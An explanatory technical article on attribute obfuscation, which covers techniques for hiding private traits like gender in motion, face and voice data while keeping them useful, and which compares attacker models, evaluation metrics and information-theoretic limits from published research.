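# Hiding a private attribute in released data while keeping the data useful

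## What is released, what is hidden and from whom

Attribute obfuscation, also called private attribute protection, is a family of privacy techniques that alter a photo, voice recording, sensor trace or text before its owner shares it. The recipient should be unable to tell one chosen fact about the person, such as gender, but still be able to use the data for their intended purpose. A trained neural network makes the change because signs of that fact are usually spread throughout the data, so a fixed rule, such as blurring one region, would not remove them.

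A typical case is a fitness app that reads a phone's accelerometer and gyroscope, which measure acceleration and rotation. The app sends the readings to a company's server, where software works out whether the user is walking, jogging or climbing stairs. The user wants that analysis, but the same readings also contain information about the user's gender, age and build, and nothing in the arrangement stops the company from extracting it. Song, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Privacy on the Fly* that Android and iOS let third-party apps read motion sensors through standard interfaces. Open-source programs for inferring personal traits from the readings already exist.

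In this case, the user decides what counts as private. The obfuscator, a learned and possibly random mapping, runs on the phone between the sensors and the application, so the service receives only altered readings. The attacker is whoever tries to infer the private fact from those readings, which here is the service itself. Yang and Ardakanian, in *PrivDiffuser* (2025), describe such a service as "honest but curious", meaning that it carries out the requested analysis faithfully but may also run others to sell the results or target advertising.

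The original record, X, is a stretch of raw data, such as two and a half seconds of motion readings. The obfuscator turns X into the released record, X'. In this example, the private attribute, S, is gender, and the useful attribute, U, is activity. The service determines U, while the user chooses S and may change it over time. An unlisted attribute is any property, such as height in this example, that nobody named as private or useful when training the obfuscator. The aim is to keep U about as predictable from X' as it was from X, while making predictions of S from X' no more accurate than guessing.

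### Inferring what the data do not state

Attribute inference means predicting a person's private attribute from data that do not state it. The attacker uses a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to assign new records to classes. For example, anyone with a public collection of motion recordings labelled with each person's gender can train a classifier on it, then use the classifier to predict the gender of other people from their recordings.

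Deleting the gender column does not prevent this. Sensor data usually have no such column. In Yang and Ardakanian's example, a smartwatch has no sensor for body weight, but its other sensors may allow an estimate. Where a table of personal details does exist, the remaining columns often reveal the deleted one. In *Protecting Sensory Data against Sensitive Inferences*, Malekzadeh and Cavallaro (2018) found that a single height cut-off of 172 cm predicted gender with 84% accuracy among the participants of MotionSense and MobiAct, two public collections of phone recordings.

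A classifier predicts gender from motion alone much more accurately when it has been trained on other recordings of the same people. In Malekzadeh and Cavallaro's experiments, accuracy for such people was 95.15% on MotionSense and 93.74% on MobiAct. For people who were not in the training data, it fell to 75.35% and 66.18%. Two thirds of the MobiAct participants in that experiment were men, so answering "male" every time would give about the same accuracy as the 66.18% on MobiAct.

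Later experiments on MotionSense mostly follow the easier design, in which the same people appear in the training and test data. With the same 24 people in both sets, *PASS* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports 98.0% accuracy in classifying gender from the original recordings, and Yang and Ardakanian report 93.52%. A classifier can reach this accuracy partly by recognizing individuals whose gender it has already learned. These results are therefore a fair baseline for comparing obfuscators but a poor estimate of the privacy risk to someone who is not in the training data.

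A much larger study of a different attribute gives better evidence about strangers. In *A-GE*, Gharib, Cascone and Zizi (2026) used about 250 participants to develop a system that judges from phone motion whether the user has reached a minimum age, then tested it on about 350 others. With the minimum age set at 16, it was right up to 93.8% of the time. All three work for the company that develops the system, and they present it as a way to check age without identity documents. But the result implies that an app with access to the sensors could be used to infer something about its users' age, whether or not they had agreed to a check.

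### Measuring the leak in bits

Information theory can express the aim exactly. The entropy of an attribute is the average uncertainty about it before anyone looks at the data. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The gender of a person picked at random from MotionSense, which has 14 men and 10 women, has an entropy of about 0.98 bits. This is slightly lower than for the coin toss because guessing "man" is right a little more than half the time.

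Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from seeing another. The mutual information between released record and gender, written I(X'; S), is zero if X' reveals nothing about gender, and in MotionSense it cannot exceed 0.98 bits. For one private and one useful attribute, Chen and colleagues state the task as finding the obfuscator that minimizes

I(X'; S) − λ I(X'; U) − μ I(X'; X)

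where λ and μ are weights that the designer sets. The first term penalizes information about gender. The second rewards information about activity, and the third rewards whatever else survives of the original record, for the benefit of later uses that nobody has thought of yet. Chen and colleagues assume that X fully determines both S and U. On that assumption the original recording holds all 0.98 bits about gender, and the obfuscator has to remove every one of them while disturbing the rest as little as possible. When S and U are correlated, it cannot fully do both.

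Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for images or sensor data, so designers train a classifier to predict S from X' and use its success to estimate the leak. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the choice of classifier.

### Anonymization and encryption

Anonymization cuts the link between a record and a named person. Malekzadeh, Clegg and colleagues (2018), in *Mobile Sensor Data Anonymization*, built an obfuscator for this purpose and tested it on 24 users. A classifier could tell which user had produced a released record less than 7% of the time, while activity recognition stayed above 92%. Identity can thus be the private attribute S. But removing identity does not remove gender, since a recording that nobody can trace to a name may still be recognizable as a woman's. A fitness service also generally knows whose account the data comes from anyway.

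The older methods for tables have a similar problem. Under k-anonymity, each record shares its identifying fields with at least k − 1 others, so that an attacker cannot single anyone out. But if everyone in a group is a woman, the attacker learns their gender without knowing which record belongs to whom. Two refinements, l-diversity and t-closeness, address this by requiring each group to contain a mix of values for the private attribute, preferably in the same proportions as in the whole dataset. This is similar to attribute obfuscation, and Chen and colleagues present their method as an extension of the idea to data such as images and sound.

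Ordinary encryption protects data from outsiders on the way to the server, but not from the server's owner, who holds the key. Homomorphic encryption would let a service compute on data it cannot read, but its overhead is high. Samuelson (2026), in *Informationally Compressive Anonymization*, cites CryptoNets, an encrypted image-recognition system in which a 784-byte picture grows to about 367.5 megabytes. Packing 4,096 pictures together reduces this to about 92 kilobytes each, still more than a hundred times the original size. Samuelson is an executive at a company with a competing product, and encryption can do better than the original CryptoNets. However, Yang and Ardakanian also find homomorphic encryption impractical for small devices that must run deep learning.

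### Differential privacy and the price of indiscriminate noise

Differential privacy is the best-known formal standard in the field. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes it as a technology that quantifies the risk to individuals when their information appears in a dataset. *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (2025) explains that its several versions differ in who is trusted with the raw data.

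In the central version, a trusted organization collects everyone's raw data and adds random noise to what it publishes, so that including or leaving out any one person changes the result very little. This suits a census table. In the fitness case, the party collecting the data is the untrusted one, and it receives one person's recording rather than a statistic about many people.

The local version needs no trusted collector, because each user randomizes their own record before sending it. The guarantee covers any two possible records x₁ and x₂. For every set of outputs, the probability that x₁ produces an output in the set is at most e^ε times the probability for x₂, plus a small allowance δ. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the two probabilities can differ by only about 10%. This applies even when one record is of someone jogging and the other is of someone walking. Both must lead to nearly the same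 outputs, so the service cannot tell jogging from walking. In *CLOAK*, Yang and Ardakanian (2025) call the guarantee "attribute-agnostic" because the noise suppresses information without regard to which part the user wanted to keep.

Continuous data are even harder to protect with noise. One stride looks much like the next, so noise that would disguise a single short window protects less and less as similar windows accumulate. Malekzadeh and colleagues concluded that noise strong enough to protect the whole stream would leave nothing useful in it.

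Chen and colleagues tested four noise-based methods on photographs of faces, and all four damaged useful attributes more than gender, the attribute to be hidden. They trained classifiers on the noisy pictures and scored each attribute from 0 (no better than always guessing the most common class) to 100% (as accurate as on the original pictures). DP-Image hid gender best, but gender still scored 79.6%, while five attributes that the user would have liked to keep, such as smiling, averaged 72.4%. The comparison includes only one noise setting per method. The designers of these methods mainly wanted to conceal whether a person's data were present at all, so the results don't show that the methods fail at that task. More noise is unlikely to help hide gender while keeping the pictures useful, because the useful attributes were already damaged more than gender was.

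Small amounts of noise hide the private attribute poorly. Song and colleagues limited every change to a motion reading to at most 5% of that sensor's standard deviation. Differential-privacy noise within this limit reduced a gender classifier's F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) from 0.928 to 0.836 on MotionSense. Changes with the same limit, but designed to mislead gender classifiers, reduced it to 0.611. Noise this tightly limited offers little formal guarantee, so the comparison is weak evidence about differential privacy itself. It does suggest that the same amount of distortion hides the private attribute better when designed for that purpose, at least against the kind of classifier it was designed to mislead.

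Yang and Ardakanian see a problem with combining the two approaches by extracting the private attribute, adding noise to that alone and rebuilding the record around it. The formal guarantee would then hold only if the rest of the record carried no trace of the attribute, which they say is extremely difficult to achieve.

### Releasing features or releasing data

An obfuscator's output doesn't have to look like the original data. Many obfuscators contain an encoder, a network that condenses a record into a short list of numbers called a feature vector. A decoder turns a feature vector into a full record. An encoder and a decoder trained together to reproduce their input form an autoencoder.

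Some systems train the encoder to keep U and discard S, then release the feature vector itself. An application written for accelerometer readings cannot interpret an arbitrary list of numbers, so the service would have to rebuild its software around the encoder. A service that is secretly profiling its users has little reason to do that.

A short vector does not guarantee privacy, because a binary attribute takes up at most one bit and even a single number can easily hold that much. Samuelson reduced images of handwritten digits from 784 pixels to two numbers. A simple classifier identified the digit from those two numbers 98.61% of the time, compared with 92.42% for the same type of classifier on the full images. The encoder had learned from the digit labels, so it had already done most of the classifying. Samuelson argues that the two numbers protect privacy because nobody could reconstruct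 an image from them. That may be true, but someone could still infer a private attribute without reconstructing the image.

The alternative is to release data in the original format. *Blinder* (2022), an obfuscation system for phone sensors, cuts MobiAct recordings into segments of 768 numbers from six sensor channels. A same-format obfuscator would return 768 numbers that an existing application can read as if they came from the sensors. Researchers often produce these numbers with a generative model, a network trained to create realistic new data. Matching the format ensures only that the application will run, so one still has to test whether it recognizes the activity correctly.

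### The recurring datasets

Four public datasets come up again and again in this research.

| Dataset | Contents | Usual private and useful attributes |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 202,599 photos of faces, each with 40 yes/no labels | Gender; smiling, young |
| AudioMNIST | 30,000 clips of 60 speakers saying the ten digits in English | Gender; digit |
| MotionSense | Motion of an iPhone 6s in the front pocket of 24 people doing six activities | Gender, sometimes identity; activity |
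| MobiAct | Motion of a Samsung Galaxy S3 carried by 66 people doing 12 activities | Gender or weight group; activity |

Experiments on the same named dataset may use different data. Malekzadeh and Cavallaro used MobiAct data from 48 people, while Yang and Ardakanian used data from 36. Experiments on MotionSense commonly leave out sitting and standing because a stationary phone records little to distinguish the two. Chen and colleagues first used a pretrained speech model to convert the AudioMNIST recordings into features, so their released records cannot be played as audio.

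All four datasets record gender as one of two classes, in unequal proportions. In Chen and colleagues' versions of the data, always guessing the more common class is right 80% of the time on AudioMNIST and 57% on MotionSense. An attacker who is right 80% of the time has therefore learned nothing about gender from the AudioMNIST data but a good deal from the MotionSense data.

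## Measuring whether an attribute is hard to infer and the data still useful

A classifier may fail to predict the private attribute from released records because the records no longer contain it, or because the classifier is poorly suited to the obfuscator's output. In the second case, a better classifier might succeed, so the choice of attacking classifier matters at least as much as the choice of score.

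### Three attackers

The co-trained attacker is a classifier that the designer trains to predict S from X' while adjusting the obfuscator to make it fail. Once training ends, the designer can use this classifier as a test without training another one. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) scored their obfuscator this way in *MaSS*. No real attacker would choose this classifier, because the obfuscator was trained to defeat it.

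A raw-data attacker needs only original records with known private labels, such as a public dataset. The attacker trains a classifier on those records and applies it unchanged to any data they receive, perhaps without knowing that an obfuscator exists. Yang and Ardakanian use this attacker in the main tests of PrivDiffuser, with a larger network than the classifiers inside the obfuscator. In *CLOAK*, they defend the assumption that the attacker is unaware of the obfuscation by arguing that people may obfuscate only some of their data, so a service cannot tell which records are altered.

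A retrained attacker waits until the obfuscator is finished, runs records with known private labels through it, and trains a new classifier on the results. Chen and colleagues call this a "Probing Attack" in *PASS*. Their attacker can query the obfuscator and has its training data, but doesn't need to know its architecture or how the designer trained it. This requires little when the obfuscator runs on phones, because anyone who installs it could run a public dataset through it. An attacker could also learn the true labels of some people who have already released data. The attacker in *Anonymizing Sensor Data on the Edge* (2020) has such labels for 20% of the released data.

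Research on hiding speakers' identities ranks attackers in a similar way. In *Evaluating Voice Conversion-based Privacy Protection against Informed Attackers* (2019), the "ignorant" attacker works only with unaltered speech. The "semi-informed" attacker knows the conversion algorithm and how it picks target voices, and the "informed" attacker also knows which voice it picked each time. *Anonymizing Speech* (2023) describes the semi-informed attacker as the most realistic, since knowing the target voice for every utterance is impractical. Much like the semi-informed attacker, the retrained attacker can run the obfuscator but does not see the random choices it made for any particular record.

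Retraining gives the strongest test of the three, for a reason that Chen and colleagues prove in *PASS*. Let P(S|X') be the best possible prediction of the private attribute from a released record, and P_φ(S|X') the prediction of some classifier φ. If the designer uses φ to estimate the mutual information, the estimate falls short of the true value by

I(X'; S) − I_φ(X'; S) = average of KL( P(S|X') ‖ P_φ(S|X') ) ≥ 0

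KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, so any such estimate is a lower bound on the true leak, apart from sampling error. Retraining brings the estimate closer to the true leak by fitting the classifier to the released records. Co-training can widen the gap, because the obfuscator reduces the estimated leak just as well by confusing φ as by removing information. On MotionSense, attackers inferring gender from the output of six obfuscators scored at most 18.2% when co-trained and at least 56.0% when retrained, on a scale where 0 matches guessing and 100% matches performance on unprotected data.

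A retrained classifier can still fail to infer the attribute because it is too small or has too little training data. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Action Recognition* that an attacker may use any model, so they try many different classifiers on the released videos and report the highest accuracy any of them reaches.

### Choosing a baseline for accuracy

Accuracy is easy to understand but means little without a baseline. The normalized accuracy gain (NAG), which comes from *MaSS*, uses the majority baseline as its zero:

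NAG = max( 0, (Acc − Acc_majority) / (Acc_original − Acc_majority) )

Acc is the accuracy on released records and Acc_original is the accuracy on original ones. In the version of MotionSense used there, always guessing "man" is right 56.99% of the time, and a classifier reaches 98.17% on the original recordings. An earlier obfuscator called BDQ reduced the classifier's accuracy to 61.84%. BDQ's NAG for gender is therefore (61.84 − 56.99) / (98.17 − 56.99), or about 12%. A good obfuscator has a low NAG for private attributes and a high NAG for useful ones.

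In *CLOAK*, Yang and Ardakanian instead measure privacy loss as the distance between accuracy and uniform guessing, |Acc − 1/k| for an attribute with k classes. They assume that the attacker does not know how common each class is. This works well when the classes are about equal in size, but it can mislead badly when they are not. AudioMNIST has 16 accent classes, so uniform guessing is right 6.25% of the time, but about 68% of the clips have the most common accent. Always naming that accent, without listening to any recordings, would give a privacy loss of 62 points. CLOAK's loss for accent was 47.35 points, which looks like a serious leak but corresponds to an accuracy of 53.6%, well below the 68% from always naming the most common accent. Yang and Ardakanian explain that the classifier was putting most clips in the dominant class, and they report its F1 score as 5.82%.

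Chen and colleagues also combine privacy and usefulness into one score in *PASS*, by subtracting the average NAG of the private attributes from that of the useful ones. Releasing the data unchanged scores 0, as does releasing nothing. In their AudioMNIST test, an obfuscator called GAP scored −7.1% and the one from Malekzadeh and colleagues scored −4.3%, which makes the second look slightly better. But GAP hid gender much better, with a NAG of 13.3% compared with 78.4% for the other obfuscator. Someone who mainly wants to hide gender would want to see the two averages separately.

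### A leak that accuracy does not detect

NAG can be zero even when the released data contain information about the private attribute. Suppose 100 speakers, 80 of them men, each release one record. The only information about gender in each record is a signal that is "high" for 75% of the women and 25% of the men.

| Signal | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Low | 5 | 60 | 65 |

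Most speakers with a high signal are men, as are most with a low signal, so the best guess is always "male". The best possible accuracy is therefore 80%, the same as the majority baseline, and NAG is 0.

The signal is informative all the same. Women make up 43% of the high group and 8% of the low group, compared with 20% overall, so an advertiser trying to reach women could more than double their share by targeting the high group. Mutual information puts a number on this. Before seeing the signal, the attacker's uncertainty about gender is

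H(S) = −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.722 bits

The same formula gives 0.985 bits for the high group, where the proportions are 15/35 and 20/35, and 0.391 bits for the low group, where they are 5/65 and 60/65. Weighting the two groups by size gives the average uncertainty that remains:

H(S|X') ≈ 0.35 × 0.985 + 0.65 × 0.391 ≈ 0.599 bits

The signal therefore carries 0.722 − 0.599 ≈ 0.12 bits, about a sixth of all there is to know about gender in this group.

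Balanced accuracy also detects the leak. It is the average of the percentage of women and the percentage of men that the attacker classifies correctly. Always answering "male" gets every man right and every woman wrong, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. Answering "female" only when the signal is high gets 75% of each group right, so its balanced accuracy is 75%. The ordinary accuracy of this second rule is also 75%, which is lower than the 80% from always answering "male", so an attacker who cares only about ordinary accuracy would have no reason to use it.

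The proportions in this example match those for gender in AudioMNIST. In one experiment in *MaSS*, several obfuscators left the attacker with an accuracy of exactly 80.00%, the same as a classifier that always answers "male". A NAG of 0 doesn't show whether those obfuscators leaked anything. The training procedure in *MaSS* is more sensitive than its published score. It penalizes the obfuscator according to the attacker's cross-entropy, a measure of error that depends on the probabilities assigned to each class. A signal like the one in the example would reduce that error.

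### Why accuracy far below chance is also a leak

If the classes are equal in size and the attacker's classifier is right only 10% of the time, gender is poorly protected, because an attacker who reverses every answer is right 90% of the time. A classifier that was always wrong would reveal gender perfectly. The attacker needs to know the gender of only a few people to discover that the answers need reversing. An attacker who retrains the classifier on the true labels doesn't need this step, because the classifier learns the reversed relationship directly.

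Whether a low accuracy reveals a leak depends on the class sizes. With two equal classes, answers unrelated to the record are right about half the time, so a clear departure from 50% in either direction is evidence of a leak. In the 80/20 population, a classifier that ignores the record can be right anywhere from 20% to 80% of the time, depending on how often it answers "male", so only an accuracy outside that range proves a leak by itself. With three or more classes, an attacker can't simply reverse the answers but can still easily undo a consistent substitution. For example, if an obfuscator always makes one weight group look like the next, an attacker who learns the pattern can recover the original groups.

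For this reason, Yang and Ardakanian set PrivDiffuser's target for a two-class attribute at 50% rather than 0%. They object that the score in *MaSS* treats any accuracy below guessing as no worse than guessing, and Chen and colleagues do say there that they consider all such results "equally effective". The objection is right in principle but makes little difference to these results. In the MotionSense experiment, for example, MaSS reduced the attacker's accuracy to 56.86%, barely below the baseline of 56.99%. The objection matters much more for obfuscators that replace the private attribute with its opposite, and for attackers who do not retrain.

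*Anonymizing Sensor Data on the Edge* gives an example of that danger. When the obfuscator altered the data by a fixed rule, the attacker with labels for 20% of the released records identified gender with 98.8% accuracy. When the alteration was partly random, the attacker no longer had one fixed pattern to reverse, so accuracy fell to 77.2%, which is still a substantial leak.

### Entropy and mutual information as scores

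Another way to avoid overshooting is to change the obfuscator's goal. Roy and Boddeti (2019), in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, compared two goals. The older one was to minimize the probability that the attacker assigns to the true class, which rewards making the attacker confidently wrong. Their alternative was to maximize the entropy of the attacker's prediction, which is highest when the attacker assigns every class the same probability. *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (2025) uses the same idea by minimizing the KL divergence between a classifier's prediction and the uniform distribution.

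Attacker entropy can be computed without true labels, but it is a weak score on its own. A classifier's predictions may have high entropy only because it was poorly trained. The uniform distribution is also the wrong target when classes are unequal. Someone who knows only that 80% of the speakers are men should give each speaker an 80% chance of being a man, which has an entropy of 0.722 bits rather than the maximum of 1. An attacker who predicts 50/50 for everybody in that group is ignoring the proportions, so the high entropy is poor evidence of what the data contain. High entropy for an individual also doesn't rule out a leak. In the earlier example, the attacker learns something from a speaker's high signal, yet the entropy rises from 0.722 to 0.985 bits.

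Mutual information avoids these problems because it doesn't depend on any particular attacker. *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation* (2019) uses it to prove that every attacker's error rate is at least of the order of H / log(1/H), where H is the uncertainty about S that remains after seeing the released features. This guarantee covers even attackers nobody has built yet, provided they have no other source of information about the person's private attribute. In practice, designers have to estimate H from a classifier's cross-entropy, which on average is at least as large as H, so a weak classifier makes the guarantee look stronger than it is.

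Yang and Ardakanian tested PrivDiffuser on the MobiAct data, using a separate neural network to estimate the mutual information between the recordings and gender. The estimate was 0.683 for the original recordings. As they made PrivDiffuser suppress gender more strongly, the estimate fell to 0.451 and then rose to 0.623. They attribute the rise to overshooting, as the released data began to show signs of the opposite gender.

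Even the lowest of these estimates is worryingly high. They are probably in nats, the usual unit for this estimator, and a two-class attribute holds at most 0.693 nats. If so, about two thirds of the information about gender was still present at the best setting. Yet in the main experiment, which used the same suppression strength but put less emphasis on preserving activity, the raw-data attacker identified gender correctly only 51.43% of the time. Neural estimates of mutual information are rough and the settings were not identical, so the comparison doesn't prove that a better attacker would succeed, but it is a good reason to try a retrained one before concluding that the information is gone.

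### Testing usefulness

Usefulness can also be measured with either a frozen or a retrained model. A frozen task model is a classifier for the useful attribute that its owner trained on original records and applies unchanged to released ones. This tests whether an existing service could use the released data without changing anything. Retraining or fine-tuning the task model on released records with their true useful labels tests whether those records still contain information about the useful attribute.

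Results can differ greatly between fine-tuned and frozen models, because information can survive in a form that existing models cannot use. When Yang and Ardakanian tested MaSS for comparison with CLOAK, a fine-tuned model recognized activity on MotionSense with 79.90% accuracy, while a frozen model managed 15.83%. For spoken digits on AudioMNIST, the figures were 97.72% and 10.28%, the latter no better than guessing among ten digits. Chen and colleagues, who also developed MaSS, found much the same in *PASS*: on MotionSense, MaSS's NAG for activity was 93.8% with fine-tuning and 0 without it.

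The frozen result is the relevant one for a service that doesn't know its users are obfuscating their data. Fine-tuning would require it to obtain released records with correct labels. The retrained result is more relevant when the data's owner and the recipient cooperate, for example when a hospital gives altered recordings to a research group. Frozen models can also work on data from MaSS. Chen and colleagues altered face photographs and ran an existing program that locates facial landmarks on them. The positions it found differed from those on the original photographs by 3.30%, less than its usual 3.94% error on another set of faces.

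Chen and colleagues show in *MaSS* that if the designer also freezes the task model while training the obfuscator, the frozen model underestimates the useful information in the released data. The error is again a KL divergence, and it has no upper limit, so they let the task model adapt during training. This is a sound way to estimate information, but the training objective then doesn't favor keeping the data readable by existing models.

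An evaluation should consider the attacker and the task model together. If obfuscated data differ from what a frozen task model was trained on, they probably differ just as much from what a raw-data attacker was trained on, and the attacker may fail for that reason alone. Letting the task model adapt but not the attacker favours the obfuscator on both utility and privacy. The hardest test for an obfuscator is a retrained attacker with a frozen task model. *AnonyNoise* (2024), which hides identity rather than an attribute such as gender, lets both adapt. It freezes the trained obfuscator, then retrains the attacker and fine-tunes the task model on the obfuscator's output.

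In *MaSS*, Chen and colleagues test what happens to unlisted attributes by withholding an attribute's labels during training and using them only for evaluation. When they withheld the activity labels on MotionSense, a classifier tuned on the released data still recognized activity with 92.42% accuracy, compared with 97.64% on the original data. In *PASS*, Chen and colleagues raised the NAG of the speaker's age on AudioMNIST from 27.6% when they withheld the age labels to 77.0% when they listed age, accent and identity as useful along with the digit.

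This test can exaggerate how much of the rest of the data survives, because a withheld attribute may be closely related to a listed one. On CelebA, *PASS* lists smiling as useful and withholds "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open", both of which tend to go with a smile. Researchers also disagree about whether unlisted attributes should remain predictable. Chen and colleagues want them to, so that the data can serve future uses. In *CLOAK*, Yang and Ardakanian want them to become unpredictable, because the user may later decide that they are private.

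### The five SUIFT requirements

Chen and colleagues gathered these aims into five requirements in *MaSS*, under the acronym SUIFT, and *PASS* adopts the same list.

| Requirement | What the obfuscator should do |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity suppression | Make the listed private attributes unpredictable |
| Utility preservation | Keep the listed useful attributes predictable |
| Invariance of sample space | Release data in the same format as the original |
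| Feature management without annotation | Control what happens to unlisted attributes |
| Theoretical basis | Derive the whole method from information theory |

The two versions differ slightly on unlisted attributes. *MaSS* lets the designer preserve or suppress them, while *PASS* only allows preserving them. CLOAK's aim of hiding them is therefore legitimate under the *MaSS* standard but a failure under the *PASS* one.

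In *MaSS*, Chen and colleagues compared 11 earlier methods against the list of five requirements and judged that only their own method fully met them all. However, the list does not specify an attacker, and MaSS was among the six obfuscators that later leaked gender to retrained attackers on MotionSense. MaSS was based in theory on a bound on mutual information, but training could enforce that bound only on the co-trained attacker's estimate.

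## How much usefulness is lost when attributes are correlated

When the private and useful attributes are correlated, even the best obfuscator must lose some usefulness to hide the private one. If most of the joggers in a dataset are men, a release that shows who is jogging also reveals something about gender. The only way to prevent this is to make jogging harder to recognize. The loss depends on how closely the two attributes are related, and a designer can calculate limits on it from the labels alone, before training anything.

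### Where the objective comes from

*PASS* minimizes I(X'; S) − λ I(X'; U) − μ I(X'; X), an objective whose roots in information theory are older than neural obfuscators. In *Privacy Against Statistical Inference*, Calmon and Fawaz (2012) describe a user who sends a distorted version of her data to an honest-but-curious analyst. The analyst has unlimited computing power and knows exactly how the obfuscator works and the joint distribution of S and the data, so he is at least as strong as any retrained attacker.

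Before seeing the release, Bob assigns a probability to each class of S so as to minimize his expected cost. He revises these probabilities afterwards, and the leak is the average drop in his cost. Calmon and Fawaz concentrate on the log loss, −log q(s), where q(s) is the probability that Bob gave to the true class. His lowest possible average cost is then H(S) before the release and H(S|X') after it, so the leak is

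H(S) − H(S|X') = I(X'; S)

The best obfuscator minimizes this leak while keeping the average change to the data within a limit, called the distortion budget. The problem is convex, so a solution that no small change can improve is the best overall, and standard software can find it when the data take few enough values to list. The average leak can be low even when a rare release exposes someone, so Calmon and Fawaz also study how to minimize the leak from the most revealing release. They prove that differential privacy does not, in general, limit either the average or the maximum leak.

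A distortion budget is an awkward measure of usefulness, because a small change can destroy what a service needs while a large one may leave it intact. Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014), in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, instead required the release to keep at least R bits about the original record. They called the resulting problem the privacy funnel:

minimize I(X'; S) subject to I(X'; X) ≥ R

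The name refers to the information bottleneck, an older method with the opposite aim of compressing the data as far as possible while keeping what they contain about S. The funnel is a non-convex optimization problem, so Makhdoumi and colleagues search for a solution step by step. They start by releasing the record unchanged, then repeatedly merge two possible outputs, choosing the pair whose merger removes the most information about S without going below R. Choosing the best merger at each step does not guarantee the best final result.

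They also prove that a small I(X'; S) protects against attackers with other aims. If an attacker's loss never exceeds L in size, seeing the release reduces it by at most 2√2 · L · √I(X'; S) on average, with the information in nats. Because of the square root, this guarantee is weak unless the leak is very small. For example, if the loss is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one, L is 1. A leak of 0.01 nats, about 1.4% of the information in a balanced two-class attribute, would then still allow the attacker's accuracy to rise by up to 28 percentage points.

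The later objective has a separate term for U because a release could keep nearly all the information in a photograph and still lose the one bit recording whether the person is smiling. In *MaSS*, Chen and colleagues set fixed limits, so the release may contain at most m nats of information about S and must contain at least n nats about U. In *PASS*, Chen and colleagues use the weighted sum, which they turn into a training loss on the probabilities of swapping one record for another.

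### A limit in bits

An obfuscator cannot adjust the terms of the objective independently. When X determines both attributes, every release made from it satisfies

I(X'; U) ≤ I(X'; S) + H(U|S)

where H(U|S) is the uncertainty about U that remains for someone who knows S. The proof is short. A release cannot contain more about U alone than about U and S together. What it contains about both is I(X'; S) plus whatever it adds about U for someone who already knows S, and that addition cannot exceed H(U|S).

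If the useful attribute U and the private attribute S are independent, H(U|S) equals H(U), and the limit does not restrict how much the release can reveal about U. If S determines U, H(U|S) is zero, and the release cannot contain more information about U than it leaks about S. This happens, for example, when S is a person's identity and U is their gender.

In *MaSS*, Chen and colleagues use the limit to check whether a designer's demands are compatible before training. No obfuscator can meet them unless n ≤ m + H(U|S). Their example is a set of face pictures labelled with age and hair colour. Older people more often have grey or white hair, so pictures that hide age must also lose some information about hair colour.

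In *PASS*, Chen and colleagues extend the limit to several useful attributes. The information the release contains about each attribute, added up across attributes, can be at most the sum of three terms: I(X'; S), the uncertainty that remains about all the attributes together once S is known, and their total correlation. Total correlation is the amount by which the sum of the attributes' separate entropies exceeds their joint entropy. The limit includes this term because adding up the information about each attribute counts shared information, such as what a smile and raised cheekbones have in common, more than once.

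A similar limit applies to how much information the released data X' can keep about the whole record X when S is the private attribute: I(X'; X) ≤ I(X'; S) + H(X|S). If the record determines a balanced two-class attribute, H(X|S) is one bit less than H(X). Hiding gender perfectly therefore need not remove more than about one bit from a photograph, a tiny part of its total information. This loss matters only when that bit overlaps with something the recipient wants.

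### Two attributes that agree 90% of the time

Suppose S and U each divide the population in half and agree for 90% of people. Then U = 1 for 90% of people with S = 1 and 10% of people with S = 0. If the release is independent of S, a classifier that uses only the release must predict U = 1 for the same fraction q of people in both groups.

In the group with S = 1, the classifier is wrong at least 0.9 − q of the time, because it predicts U = 1 that much less often than it occurs. In the other group, it is wrong at least q − 0.1 of the time, because it predicts U = 1 too often. The two error rates add up to at least 0.8 for any q. Since the groups are the same size, the overall error rate is at least 40%, so no classifier can predict U with more than 60% accuracy.

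A release can reach that limit by revealing U = 1 for a tenth of each group, U = 0 for another tenth and nothing for the rest.

| Released signal | 100 people with S = 1 | 100 people with S = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| "U = 1" | 10 | 10 |
| "U = 0" | 10 | 10 |
| Blank | 80, all with U = 1 | 80, all with U = 0 |

Each signal is equally common in both groups, so it reveals nothing about S. A classifier is right about all 40 people whose label is visible and half of the 160 whose label is blank, or 120 out of 200.

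The release carries an average of 0.2 bits about U per person, because it gives one bit for each of the 20% of people whose label is visible and nothing for the others, who are evenly split between the two classes. No release that hides S perfectly can carry more, because the information in bits about a balanced two-class attribute never exceeds twice the best accuracy minus one, which here is 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. The entropy limit, H(U|S), is about 0.47 bits. That much information could permit an accuracy of up to 88%, so a designer who relied on the entropy limit would be far too optimistic.

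The entropy limit is too high here because it includes information about U that only someone who already knows S can use. For example, if the release states only whether a person's S and U agree, anyone who knows S can work out U exactly, which accounts for the full 0.47 bits. Everyone else learns nothing about U, because "agree" is equally common among people with U = 1 and people with U = 0.

The obfuscator needs both U and S to produce the release in the table, because it treats the two groups differently. An obfuscator given only U could release nothing useful without leaking S, because any signal that was more common among people with U = 1 would also be more common in the group with S = 1. *Information Extraction Under Privacy Constraints* (2015) shows that, for discrete data in general, a release made from the useful data alone can be informative without any leak only if the private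 attribute is "weakly independent" of those data. For two-class attributes, this means fully independent.

*Bottleneck Problems* (2020) calls an informative release that leaks nothing "perfect privacy", and *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy* (2026) continues this research. Obfuscators for photographs and sensor data usually have an easier task than one that receives only U, because the original record also contains information about S.

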